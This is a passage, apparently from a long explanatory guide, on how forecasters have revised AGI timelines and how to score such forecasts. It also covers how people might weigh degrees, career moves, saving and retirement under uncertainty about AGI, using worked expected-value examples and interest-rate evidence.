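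Even an accurate report would not rule out the other pictures. Anthropic's pace could double as it caught up with its rivals, without any change in the industry's trend. Progress could also be very fast in 2026 and still slow down from 2030. So the second set of likelihoods is closer to what an outsider should use, and 1% for the slowdown is much too low. Someone who finds the two sets equally plausible can average the likelihoods, which gives acceleration a weight of about 54%.

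Readers can easily count this evidence more than once, because METR's report, the news coverage of it and the forecasts that moved in response all rest largely on the same Anthropic data. A reader who applied the reliable-report update again after seeing the same report convince another forecaster would raise the probability of acceleration from 78% to over 97% without learning anything new about AI.

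### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's revisions are easy to misread because different updates feature different milestones. In the table, K is Kokotajlo's median and L is Lifland's.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | L: 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone | – | K: 2028; L: 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | K: late 2029; L: early 2032 | – | K: December 2030; L: January 2035 |
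| April 2026 | K: mid-2028; L: mid-2030 | – | both about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | little change | K: by the end of 2028; L: about 2030 | little change |
| November 2026 | – | likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, in significant part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's report later surprised them about the size of this speedup.

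The group also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event two years into the scenario would happen just over three years in. Observer (2026) reported that the authors now thought AGI would probably arrive between 2029 and 2032.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in its April 2026 update, after switching to METR's revised tasks and adding three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. In August the group graded progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but its dates barely changed.

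By November, its estimate of AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers only AI's effect on the pace of progress, and it comes from METR's estimate for one company. The August grade averaged many measures, and AI's contribution to software research was among those furthest behind. The two results therefore don't show that the scenario as a whole went from too fast to too slow in three months.

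The forecasts' assumptions about a deliberate slowdown in AI development also changed. Until August, some of the authors assumed there would be none, while the group's published notes implied that they had allowed for one. They then decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. This change may explain part of any difference between the earlier and later rows of the table.

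Other forecasters have also revised their dates. According to 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. It had fallen to 2031 by December 2024 and risen to 2033 by February 2026. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

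Critics and supporters both tend to mistake a revised forecast for proof of who was right. In November 2025, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* took the forecasters' later dates as confirmation that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A year later, the same forecasters thought it might well arrive before 2028. Neither revision shows who was right, because the deadline has not passed.

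### Why revisions should not drift

A well-calibrated forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expect next month's evidence to raise the probability on average, it should already be higher today.

The worked update follows this rule. Before the reliable report came out, the forecaster's own numbers gave it a 12.8% chance of appearing. If it appeared, acceleration would rise from 20% to 78%. If it did not, acceleration would fall to about 11.5%. The average is

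0.128 × 78% + 0.872 × 11.5% = 20%

The rule allows the number of upward and downward moves to differ. In this example, seven times out of eight the forecaster learns nothing dramatic and lowers the probability a little. A long run of small moves in one direction, with an occasional large move in the other, can be reasonable.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The median arrival date is then always about 6.6 years away, so each year without AGI moves it one year later, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. A forecast that always puts AGI the same number of years away can therefore be well calibrated, although people often mock such forecasts.

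The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its forecasts show no steady drift. When it announced the April revision, it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. But it has made too few revisions to test its calibration. The Metaculus median moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and 2024, which looks more like a slow reaction to evidence. It could also be a fair response to several large surprises, since language models improved enormously over those years.

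In August, the group had forecast less than a 4% chance of the speed-up it inferred in November. Outcomes that unlikely should still occur about once in 25 forecasts, so one miss doesn't show that the group was poorly calibrated. But others also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasters who read each other's work and use the same data tend to be wrong together, so their errors are weaker evidence about calibration than the same number of independent errors.

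Judgments about a forecast's accuracy may also change before its target date arrives. In August, Lifland wrote that his 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than his old model's forecast of December 2028. By November, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

### The dispute over the November shift

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had made the major ones earlier. His complaint that the shift was overdue has some support. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its report on Opus 5.5, so METR's finding should have been only a small surprise to anyone who read that report at the time. However, it was reasonable to give a company's account of itself less weight until somebody outside had looked at the data.

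Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. Tadepalli's objections to a 2027 date are also reasons not to expect it that year.

Naam rejects the charts themselves. He thinks the pace on benchmarks could easily double while work inside companies improves slowly, so in the worked example a doubling should hardly change the weights. He also calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete to publish the kind of information OpenAI has. His workplace data comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate is for Anthropic, so both could be accurate for the companies they cover.

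The public evidence supports shifting forecasts substantially towards earlier dates, but not certainty about 2027. More detailed figures from Anthropic would help more than further argument about the redacted report. McCandlish said in November that the company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

A forecaster should start by writing down a milestone, a condition, a few probabilities and the reasons for them. The probabilities might be the chances of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. The forecaster should date this note and leave it unedited, because people remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.

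The next step is to list observations that would change the probabilities, and to choose their likelihoods before anyone knows the result. An April 2026 post by Redwood Research is a good example. It called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely, but said in advance that good evidence of one would radically shorten the author's timelines. It defined such a speed-up as AI help worth as much to Anthropic as getting four hours' work from every technical employee for each hour they work now.

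A forecaster who starts from the weights of 41%, 41% and 18% might choose METR's time horizon. At the recent doubling time, the best public model would reach about 110 hours by the end of June 2027. Suppose the forecaster gives a figure above 150 hours by then a 15% chance on a steady trend, 50% under acceleration and 5% in a slowdown. A figure above 150 hours would raise the weight on acceleration from 41% to 74%, and a lower figure would reduce it to 28%. METR may not have tasks long enough to measure this, so the note should also cover that case.

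Finally, the forecaster scores each prediction when its deadline passes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they write 30% and 0.25 if they write 10%.

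A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 45%. If it arrives that year, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.30. If it doesn't, they are 0.36 and 0.20. Either result favours one of them by odds of only about four to three.

Checking calibration therefore takes many predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has publicly graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, which few commentators do. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be well calibrated if the forecasts were made at even odds but overconfident if they were made at 90%, so the count alone can't show whether the forecasts were overconfident. The 13 partial hits also show why each question should be worded to have a clear yes or no answer.

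Among 20 predictions made at 70%, a well-calibrated forecaster should get about 14 right, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Because results from so few predictions are noisy, it makes sense to begin with questions that resolve within a few months, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and the share of real tasks that agents complete. Doing well on those questions shows skill at predicting the indicators, but it doesn't test the forecaster's belief about what level of those indicators amounts to AGI.

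## Planning education and career when the date is uncertain

Someone who has put probabilities on several dates for AGI still has to decide whether to enrol in a degree, change jobs or stay put. A simple method is to list the possible futures, estimate the value of each option in each one, and average those values, weighted by probability. The probabilities are rough, so it makes sense to favour options that are easy to reverse or that would be tolerable in any of the futures.

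### A five-year degree

Suppose a degree takes five years, during which the student produces nothing, and then doubles their yearly output. Output can mean income or anything else the person wants to produce, and one unit is a year's output without the degree. Suppose also that useful working life ends when AGI arrives.

If AGI is T years away, starting work now yields T units. The degree yields 2 × (T − 5), or nothing if T is less than five. The two are equal at T = 10, so if the date were known, the degree would be the better choice only if AGI were more than ten years away. The table also includes a one-year course that raises output by 30%.

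| AGI arrives | Start work now | One-year course | Five-year degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| In 8 years | 8 | 9.1 | 6 |
| In 30 years | 30 | 37.7 | 50 |
| Even odds of 3 or 30 years | 16.5 | 20.2 | 25 |

If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3 or 30 years, the degree has an expected value of 25 units, compared with 16.5 for starting work. The degree yields three fewer units than starting work if AGI comes early and twenty more if it comes late. Starting work is the better choice only if the chance of the early date is above about 87%.

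The result also depends on how much the degree raises output. A course of study that lasts d years and multiplies output by k produces more in total than starting work immediately if AGI is more than kd/(k − 1) years away. If the five-year degree raised output by only 25%, AGI would have to be more than 25 years away. At even odds of 3 or 30 years, this degree would yield 15.6 units, slightly less than starting work. Students choosing between degrees may therefore learn more from graduates' salaries than from another AGI forecast.

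### Why planning for the median date fails

80,000 Hours suggests planning for three scenarios. In the fast one, transformative AI arrives within a few years. In the medium one, progress starts to slow around 2029, but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. In the long one, AI takes over many well-defined tasks, but the world otherwise stays fairly normal for decades. 80,000 Hours estimates the chances at very roughly 40% for the fast scenario, 30% for the medium one and 30% for everything else, including the long one.

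Suppose these scenarios mean AGI in 3, 8 and 30 years. The median is then 8 years, and someone who plans for that date will rank the degree last. Averaging over all three scenarios puts the degree first, with 16.8 units against 15.1 for the course and 12.6 for starting work. Most of the degree's value comes from the 30% chance of a long career, which planning for the median ignores.

80,000 Hours adds that its probabilities can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If 25 points move from the long scenario to the fast one, the degree falls from the best option to the worst, yielding 4.3 units compared with 5.9 for starting work and 6.3 for the course. The course comes within about 10% of the degree on the original probabilities and is the best option on the revised ones, so it suits someone who can't choose between the two sets.

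### Changing course later

A student can leave a degree, and a worker can enrol in one later. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of year 3 or year 30, and it becomes clear after two years which date is right. Suppose also that each year of work before AGI is worth 1 unit, or 2 units after a five-year degree. A student who enrols now, and leaves for work if the date is early, gets 1 unit if AGI arrives in year 3 and 50 if it arrives in year 30, for an average of 25.5. A person who works first, and enrols after two years if the date is late, gets 3 units or 48, which also averages 25.5.

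The loss from starting work is therefore much smaller than the 16.5 in the table, provided the person would actually go back to study. The two flexible plans are equally good if the two dates are equally likely, and working first is better if the early date is more likely.

Leaving a degree is usually easier than entering one, since offers of a place expire and people with a salary and children find it hard to return to student life. But news that AGI is close may come too late to help a student, while someone who learns that it is far away still has decades to study. A deferred place or a course that awards a qualification partway through therefore has extra value.

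### When work before AGI matters more

The example counts each year of work equally, whenever it happens. Many people who want to influence how AI turns out reject that assumption. They expect that if AGI comes early, few people will be working on its dangers and governments will be unprepared, so each person's work will matter more.

If a year of work before an early AGI counts w times as much as a year in the 30-year case, then at even odds starting now yields 0.5 × 3w + 15, and the degree still yields 25. Starting now is better when w exceeds about 6.7.

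Much of the urgency in career advice about AI comes from a weighting like this. Todd gave both the argument and a reply to it in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The reply is that a new college student may not graduate before an early AGI and can do little about it, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be 10 or 100 times as able to help. Todd's compromise is to plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, which balances a person's growing ability to help against the falling value of each person's help.

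Waiting is worthwhile as long as a person's ability grows by a larger factor each year than the value of their help shrinks. A tenfold gain in ten years is about 26% a year, so waiting would be a mistake only if the value of help fell by more than about a fifth every year. That could easily happen if thousands of people were joining the field, or if AGI had a high chance of arriving each year.

A first-year university student made a similar calculation in *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. Rushing into AI safety research would be worth 5 units if AGI came soon and 2 if it took longer. Staying in school would be worth 0 if AGI came soon and 50 if it took longer. On these numbers, staying in school has the higher expected value until the chance of early AGI reaches about 91%. The student admits the numbers are made up, and the answer depends almost entirely on the 50.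 At even odds, rushing would be the better choice if that figure were below 7.

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much weight to give early and late AGI dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* grants that early-AGI scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but argues that a later date gives people concerned about AI longer to build up their resources before the critical period. One reason to act early, according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *broad timelines*, is that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less useful if it comes early.

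None of this applies to someone who mainly wants an income. For them, the unweighted table is the right starting point, because a year's pay in 2028 is not worth 6.7 times a year's pay in 2040. The advice that every month before 2028 is precious is not meant for a nurse or an accountant.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours writes mainly for people who want to reduce the risks from AI and helps recruit them, so its advice leans toward that field. Its early 2025 primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, still recommends investing in oneself. The primer predicts that unusually valuable work will continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives, so it tells readers to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years. It says a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worth it.

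The formula above gives a roughly similar result. A one-year investment of that size breaks even at 4.3 years. Over 4 years it yields 3.9 units, compared with 4 without it, and over 15 years it yields 18.2, compared with 15. The loss at 4 years is therefore much smaller than the gain at 15.

The primer also varies its advice by age, because an established official or engineer has less to gain from further training than a 20-year-old, whose usefulness could still multiply. People under 24 should typically concentrate on career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials. People over 30 should concentrate on using the skills they have, and those in between could do either. Someone with experience should spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Beginners may need one to three years to build a skill first.

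80,000 Hours advises everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer or never comes. It also estimates that people can achieve at least ten times more in a path that suits them well. That estimate is no better measured than the others, but if the true figure is even half that, finding work that fits matters more than picking the right scenario.

### Planning for an income

For an employee, the important date is when employers stop paying for their work, not when AGI arrives. If pay continued for five years after AGI, the five-year degree would break even if AGI were five years away. With the same five years of pay and even odds of AGI in 3 or 30 years, the degree would yield 33 units on average, compared with 21.5 for starting work.

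Todd expects automation to raise pay in many jobs before lowering it. Qureshi, who interviewed him in May, includes Todd's example of radiologists in a summary of the interview. AI was supposed to replace radiologists, but their employment has risen, and their average pay in the US is around $500,000 a year. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI made that part 2.5 times as fast, a radiologist's overall output would rise by 25%, which is in the range Todd gives, and a hospital might respond by ordering more scans.

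Automation can increase employment in a job before reducing it, as it did for bank tellers. Cash machines halved the staff each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and total teller employment rose for 20 years. It fell once smartphones let customers bank without a branch. A teller hired early in that period could have stayed in the job for most of a career, but one hired near the end would have had to retrain. AI is improving much faster than cash machines did, so a similar rise in employment may not last 20 years. Todd also cites an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash years later once businesses have fully adopted it.

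In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd argues that AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks, because the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. The skills he lists as promising include judgement on messy practical problems, complex physical work, managing people and checking what AI produces. He also prefers fields where people would buy much more if prices fell, such as healthcare, to fields with fixed demand, such as filing tax returns.

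He advises students who could become consultants against training as plumbers, a popular response. Office jobs still pay much more, and falling office wages could take a long time to meet rising trade wages. He suggests looking for office work that is harder to automate. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be. His advice to pursue office work is sensible as long as graduates can get hired, but AI seems to be affecting entry-level hiring first.

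### Hiring and study choices so far

Fair Observer cites a study that found a decline of about 13% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 since late 2022. That is the main finding of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used US payroll records. The decline is for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

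This pattern fits Todd's account, since experienced staff do more of the judging and coordinating that AI does badly. It doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, which could also reflect technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. It is still a reason for caution about the degree example, because a degree that used to double a graduate's output does not double their income if employers no longer hire beginners.

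There is much more evidence that people worry about AI than that they have changed what they study or where they work because of it. In an August 2025 poll cited by Fair Observer, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Yet Fair Observer also describes a student at a leading university who chose computer science at age nine and is still studying it. It says educators recommended manual trades for a while, then did so less as robots improved. 80,000 Hours says it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk, but those people had sought its advice.

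Advice about particular skills can go out of date within one career. Ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told many readers to learn to code, according to its article *How to get good at something useful*. Those who did benefited from years of growth in software jobs, but the organisation now considers the case for learning to code much less clear. Fair Observer suggests that young people study what interests them and expect to retrain several times. This is vague, but a student's own interest is one of the few things they can judge with confidence when nobody knows which occupations will pay best in ten years.

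### Sohl-Dickstein's advice to young scientists

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who helped invent the diffusion models used to generate images, gave a talk at Stanford in June 2026 about planning a scientific career. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), a conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student said AGI might arrive within three years but a few minutes later described a plan to finish a PhD, take a postdoctoral job and apply for faculty positions, which Sohl-Dickstein considered a contradiction.

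The student's academic plans may have been reasonable. If the student thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within three years, those plans would still matter if it didn't. The degree example shows that long training can be the best choice even when early AGI is more likely than not. Sohl-Dickstein's criticism is right for someone who is nearly certain of the three-year date, or who has never compared the academic path with alternatives.

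He also argues that conventionally safe choices are no longer very safe. Sohl-Dickstein's slides for the 2025 version of the talk read, "There is no safe option." He reasons that if AGI creates a large risk that nobody can avoid, people who choose caution give up rewards for little protection.

The risk that AGI will make a career worthless does not favor bold careers over cautious ones if it affects both equally. Suppose a cautious career has a 90% chance of being worth 10 units and a bold one has a 40% chance of being worth 20. The cautious career has the higher expected value, 9 to 8. If AGI has a 50% chance of wiping out the value of both, the cautious career is still ahead, 4.5 to 4. The risk does count against caution when the rewards of caution come late. Someone pursuing tenure, for example, accepts years of low pay in return for security decades later, and an early AGI would destroy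 more of the value of that career than of a job that pays well now.

Sohl-Dickstein's advice on choosing projects is more persuasive. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025), he warns researchers against spending two years on a problem that they could solve in three days with the models available at the end of that time. He recommends faster, more focused collaborations and methods that improve as computing power grows, though he regrets that this discourages open-ended exploration.

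The number of projects that face this danger depends on which measure of AI ability a scientist trusts. If recent growth rates continued for two more years, METR's 50% horizon would be well over a year of full-time work, but the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks would be only about 60 hours. A mathematician whose results a computer can check has more reason to worry than a field biologist.

By June, Sohl-Dickstein had almost stopped writing or even reading code, and he urged young researchers to use AI every day. He said they should ask AI to find holes in their arguments but write the first draft themselves, because writing is how they work out what they think.

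### The barbell and the fallback

In *How to Prepare for the Next 5 Years*, Alberto borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's "barbell" strategy of combining very safe investments with small, risky bets and avoiding anything in between. The safe investments are skills such as clear writing, persuasion and managing people. The risky bet is experimenting intensively with AI tools, well beyond what one's job requires. Reading about AI without using it falls in the middle, and it makes people feel prepared but teaches them little. Alberto favors this strategy because he thinks AI's possible effects are so extreme that the average outcome is a poor guide.

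That reason is sound, and the experiments are cheap enough for almost anyone to try. But the safe end is riskier than he suggests. He says these skills will still be valuable even if AI agents take over the entire workforce, because they concern relations between people. But AGI would by definition write and reason at least as well as most people, so these skills would keep only the value that depends on a human doing the work. The middle is also not always a mistake in education, since the one-year course is a moderate choice and did well under both sets of weights.

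Mowshowitz offers a test for plans made in late 2026. A plan is bad if it requires more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He means the test to cover society's preparations as well as individuals'.

Taken literally, the test rules out every five-year degree, including those with the highest expected value. It is more useful to apply it to a whole plan. A student could enrol, keep debts low, learn to use current AI tools and do some paid work during the course. If AGI arrived in 2027, the student would lose some earnings but would have little debt and some work experience. Someone who quits a job to work on AI risk could keep a professional licence current, or agree with an employer on a date to return.

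### Two mistakes with trend lines

People often plan as if next year will resemble last year. Sohl-Dickstein opened his 2025 talk with a picture of a person standing on a steeply rising graph of economic output and expecting the future to continue in a straight line. Even specialists make this mistake about AI. In May 2026 Todd said that AI still couldn't play Pokémon better than most children. By October his organisation reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished one of the games in 50 hours, about as fast as a person. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had effectively solved the test by September 2026.

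A student who picks an occupation because AI does it badly today is assuming that AI will still do it badly throughout the course and the career after it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests turning any belief that AI will stay bad at something into a measurable test and tracking the results. A trainee translator or paralegal could do this by giving each new model the same ten pieces of real work and recording the scores.

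The opposite mistake is to treat a fitted curve as a schedule. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Image recognition improved enormously, but anyone who gave up radiology on that advice missed a decade of rising demand for radiologists. Progress can also be faster than the curve predicts. In August 2025 Sohl-Dickstein extended METR's seven-month doubling time and expected that in early 2027 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full day. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level about a year earlier than he expected.

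People who are close to finishing something lose the most by treating a curve of AI progress as a schedule for AGI. A student with one year left of a degree that doubles output should finish it if AGI is more than two years away. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3 or 30 years, finishing yields an average of 31 units, where one unit is a year's output without the degree, and dropping out yields 16.5. Finishing is better even in the three-year case, by 4 units to 3, so giving extra weight to work before an early AGI doesn't change the answer.

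## Deciding about savings, children and health

How much to save depends on when AGI arrives and on what it does to the value of money. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) describes four outcomes. Savings are worthless if AGI kills everyone and unnecessary if it brings abundance for all. If it mainly enriches the owners of capital, wages collapse and savings may be all that a worker has. If AI is an ordinary technology, savings matter as much as ever.

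The first two futures are reasons to spend more now, and the third is a reason to save more. So two people with the same timeline can reasonably make opposite choices.

### A rule for spending and saving

Economists have a standard rule for how fast a person's planned spending should grow from year to year:

(r − ρ − h)/γ

- r is the yearly return on savings after inflation.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which a person discounts enjoyment just because it comes later.
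- h is the yearly chance that savings lose all value to the saver.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as a person gets richer. If γ is 2, doubling someone's spending makes their next dollar worth a quarter as much to them.

With r = 4%, ρ = 1% and γ = 2, planned spending grows by 1.5% a year if h is zero. If h is 5%, it shrinks by 1% a year, because the person shifts spending to earlier years, when they are more likely to be able to enjoy it.

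Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, and thinks savings would become useless in half of those cases, should set h at 5%, not 10%. An 80-year-old American has roughly the same chance of dying from ordinary causes in a given year.

The rule determines how fast spending grows but not how much to save. Suppose a worker will earn the same pay for 30 years and then live for 25 years on savings alone.

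| Assumptions | Growth in planned spending | Share of pay saved in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 1.5% | 41% |
| h = 1% | 1% | 35% |
| h = 3% | 0% | 22% |
| h = 5% | −1% | 7% |
| h = 5%, and savings return 9% | 1.5% | 21% |
| h = 5%, and wages stop after 15 years | −1% | 40% |

These shares are high because the worker has no state pension, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels. A 5% hazard nearly eliminates saving. If the same worker also expects to lose all wages after 15 years, saving returns almost to its original level.

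A higher return also makes this worker save more. It may not have that effect on someone who already lives off a large fortune, because the fortune will last longer and they can afford to spend more right away.

The table assumes that h stays the same for life, which few forecasters believe. Suppose instead that h is 5% for ten years and then falls to zero, because by then AGI has either arrived or proved harmless to savings. The chance that savings become useless is then 40%, and the worker should save 28% of pay. A shortcut is to multiply the normal saving rate of 41% by the 60% chance that the money will still matter at retirement, which gives a similar answer of 25%.

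### What interest rates reveal about expectations

If investors expected AGI soon, they would face the same choice as this worker, and their decisions would raise interest rates. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023. People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so fewer people want to lend and borrowers have to pay higher rates. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low at the time, so the economists concluded that either AGI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

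The academic version, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turns the savings rule around. If spending across the economy grows at rate g, the interest rate is

r = ρ + h + γg

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% a year and 31% when growth is 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI.

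That 31% applies only if everyone is certain of the boom. Suppose investors think 30% growth might start in five years, and that otherwise growth will stay at 1%. On the same assumptions, a 50% chance of the boom gives a ten-year real rate of 6.7%, and a 10% chance gives 2.8%, compared with 2.0% if there is no chance of one. The effect is small because a bond is most valuable if the boom never comes, so its price depends mostly on those futures. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade, instead of a boom, would give 3.1%.

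Actual rates are in this lower range. On November 23, 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.78% above inflation over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that a ten-year auction on November 19 produced the highest real yield since July 2002. The thirty-year rate was 2.61% in December 2025, and its lowest value was −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*.

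This rise has explanations other than investors coming to believe in short timelines. The financial journalist David Enna attributes the 2026 increase mostly to the inflation shock of the Iran war, along with heavy government and corporate borrowing (Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Some of that corporate borrowing pays for data centres, as Halperin notes in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), so AI can raise interest rates even if no lender expects AGI.

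Studies of AI news find the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields before and after 30 dates when leading companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

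Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term interest rate that would prevail after temporary shocks pass. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, the four estimates they used fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

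The theory also has exceptions. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that AI may create better things to buy. A dollar would then bring more enjoyment in the future than today, so people would save more and interest rates would fall. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates, and that growth that is fast on average but very uncertain could lower rates because people save as a precaution.

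Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own the AI systems that replace workers, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In the second model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

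Interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors aren't highly confident of explosive growth within ten years, but they are of very little use for judging whether the chance is 2% or 15%. Halperin said in March that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Interest rates are even weaker evidence about an AGI that takes decades to change the economy.

Savers can use today's rates more directly, as a value for r. If r is 3.19% and ρ is 1%, planned spending stays flat when h is about 2.2% and rises over time when h is lower.

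### Retirement: stopping, carrying on or saving more

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He puts the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within ten years above 50%, though he doesn't consider extinction inevitable (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*).

A 50% chance of catastrophe over ten years is 6.7% a year. If that risk continued for life, the worker in the table should save nothing. If it ended after ten years, the worker should still save 23% of pay, more than half the normal amount. A high chance of early catastrophe therefore justifies saving nothing only if the saver also thinks that money would be of little use in the futures where humanity survives, or that the danger will last much longer than ten years.

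People with much lower estimates are asking the same question. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a September column in The Irish Times, asks in the rest of its headline whether to invest in a pension. By the shortcut above, a 10% chance that the money becomes useless is a reason to cut contributions by about a tenth.

Other people carry on as before. A discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, contains several versions of the reasoning. One contributor expects money not to matter in either the best or the worst outcome, and so prepares for the outcomes in which it does. This is right about what savings can achieve, but it ignores that the same money could pay for a holiday this year, which would bring enjoyment whatever happens later, while a pension helps only in some futures. Another contributor still plans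 to build up a large fund and retire early, partly because giving up the plan would cause anxiety. That is a legitimate reason to save, since savings also provide peace of mind.

The case for saving more is that people may not be able to earn wages for much longer. In Maresca's first model, a household that is 10% richer when AGI arrives gets control of 10% more AI labour. Every household saves more to get ahead, but because they all do, none gains relative to the others and all consume less in the meantime. Maresca assumes the link between wealth and control, so the model isn't evidence that ordinary savings would secure anyone a share of AI's output. Mironov also notes that savings might be too small to matter or that property rights might not survive.

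A less extreme version doesn't need AGI. Pensky (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, describes a model from the investment company BlackRock in which AI raises or lowers a worker's income. BlackRock compared a sudden change with gradual changes over ten years. Households that saw a gradual change coming could adjust their saving early, while those that didn't had to cut spending more sharply or take more investment risk later in life. Pensky recommends saving slightly more and keeping a carefully chosen share of the money in stocks.

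BlackRock sells retirement funds, and the article promotes several of them. BlackRock's model leaves out futures in which savings become useless, so it doesn't address Soares's argument. The advice is still reasonable for someone whose main fear is a pay cut. BlackRock also considered the possibility that AI will lengthen lives. In the earlier example with h at zero, ten more years of retirement would raise first-year saving from 41% to 46% of pay.

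Mistakes about saving are fairly easy to correct if the saver notices them early. Suppose someone plans to save the same amount each year for 30 years at a 4% return. Skipping the first five years reduces the final sum by 26%, and catching up requires 35% higher contributions over the remaining 25 years. Skipping the first ten reduces it by 47%, and catching up requires 88% higher contributions over the remaining 20. Someone who saves 10% of their pay for five years and then never needs the money has spent half a year's pay less than they could have.

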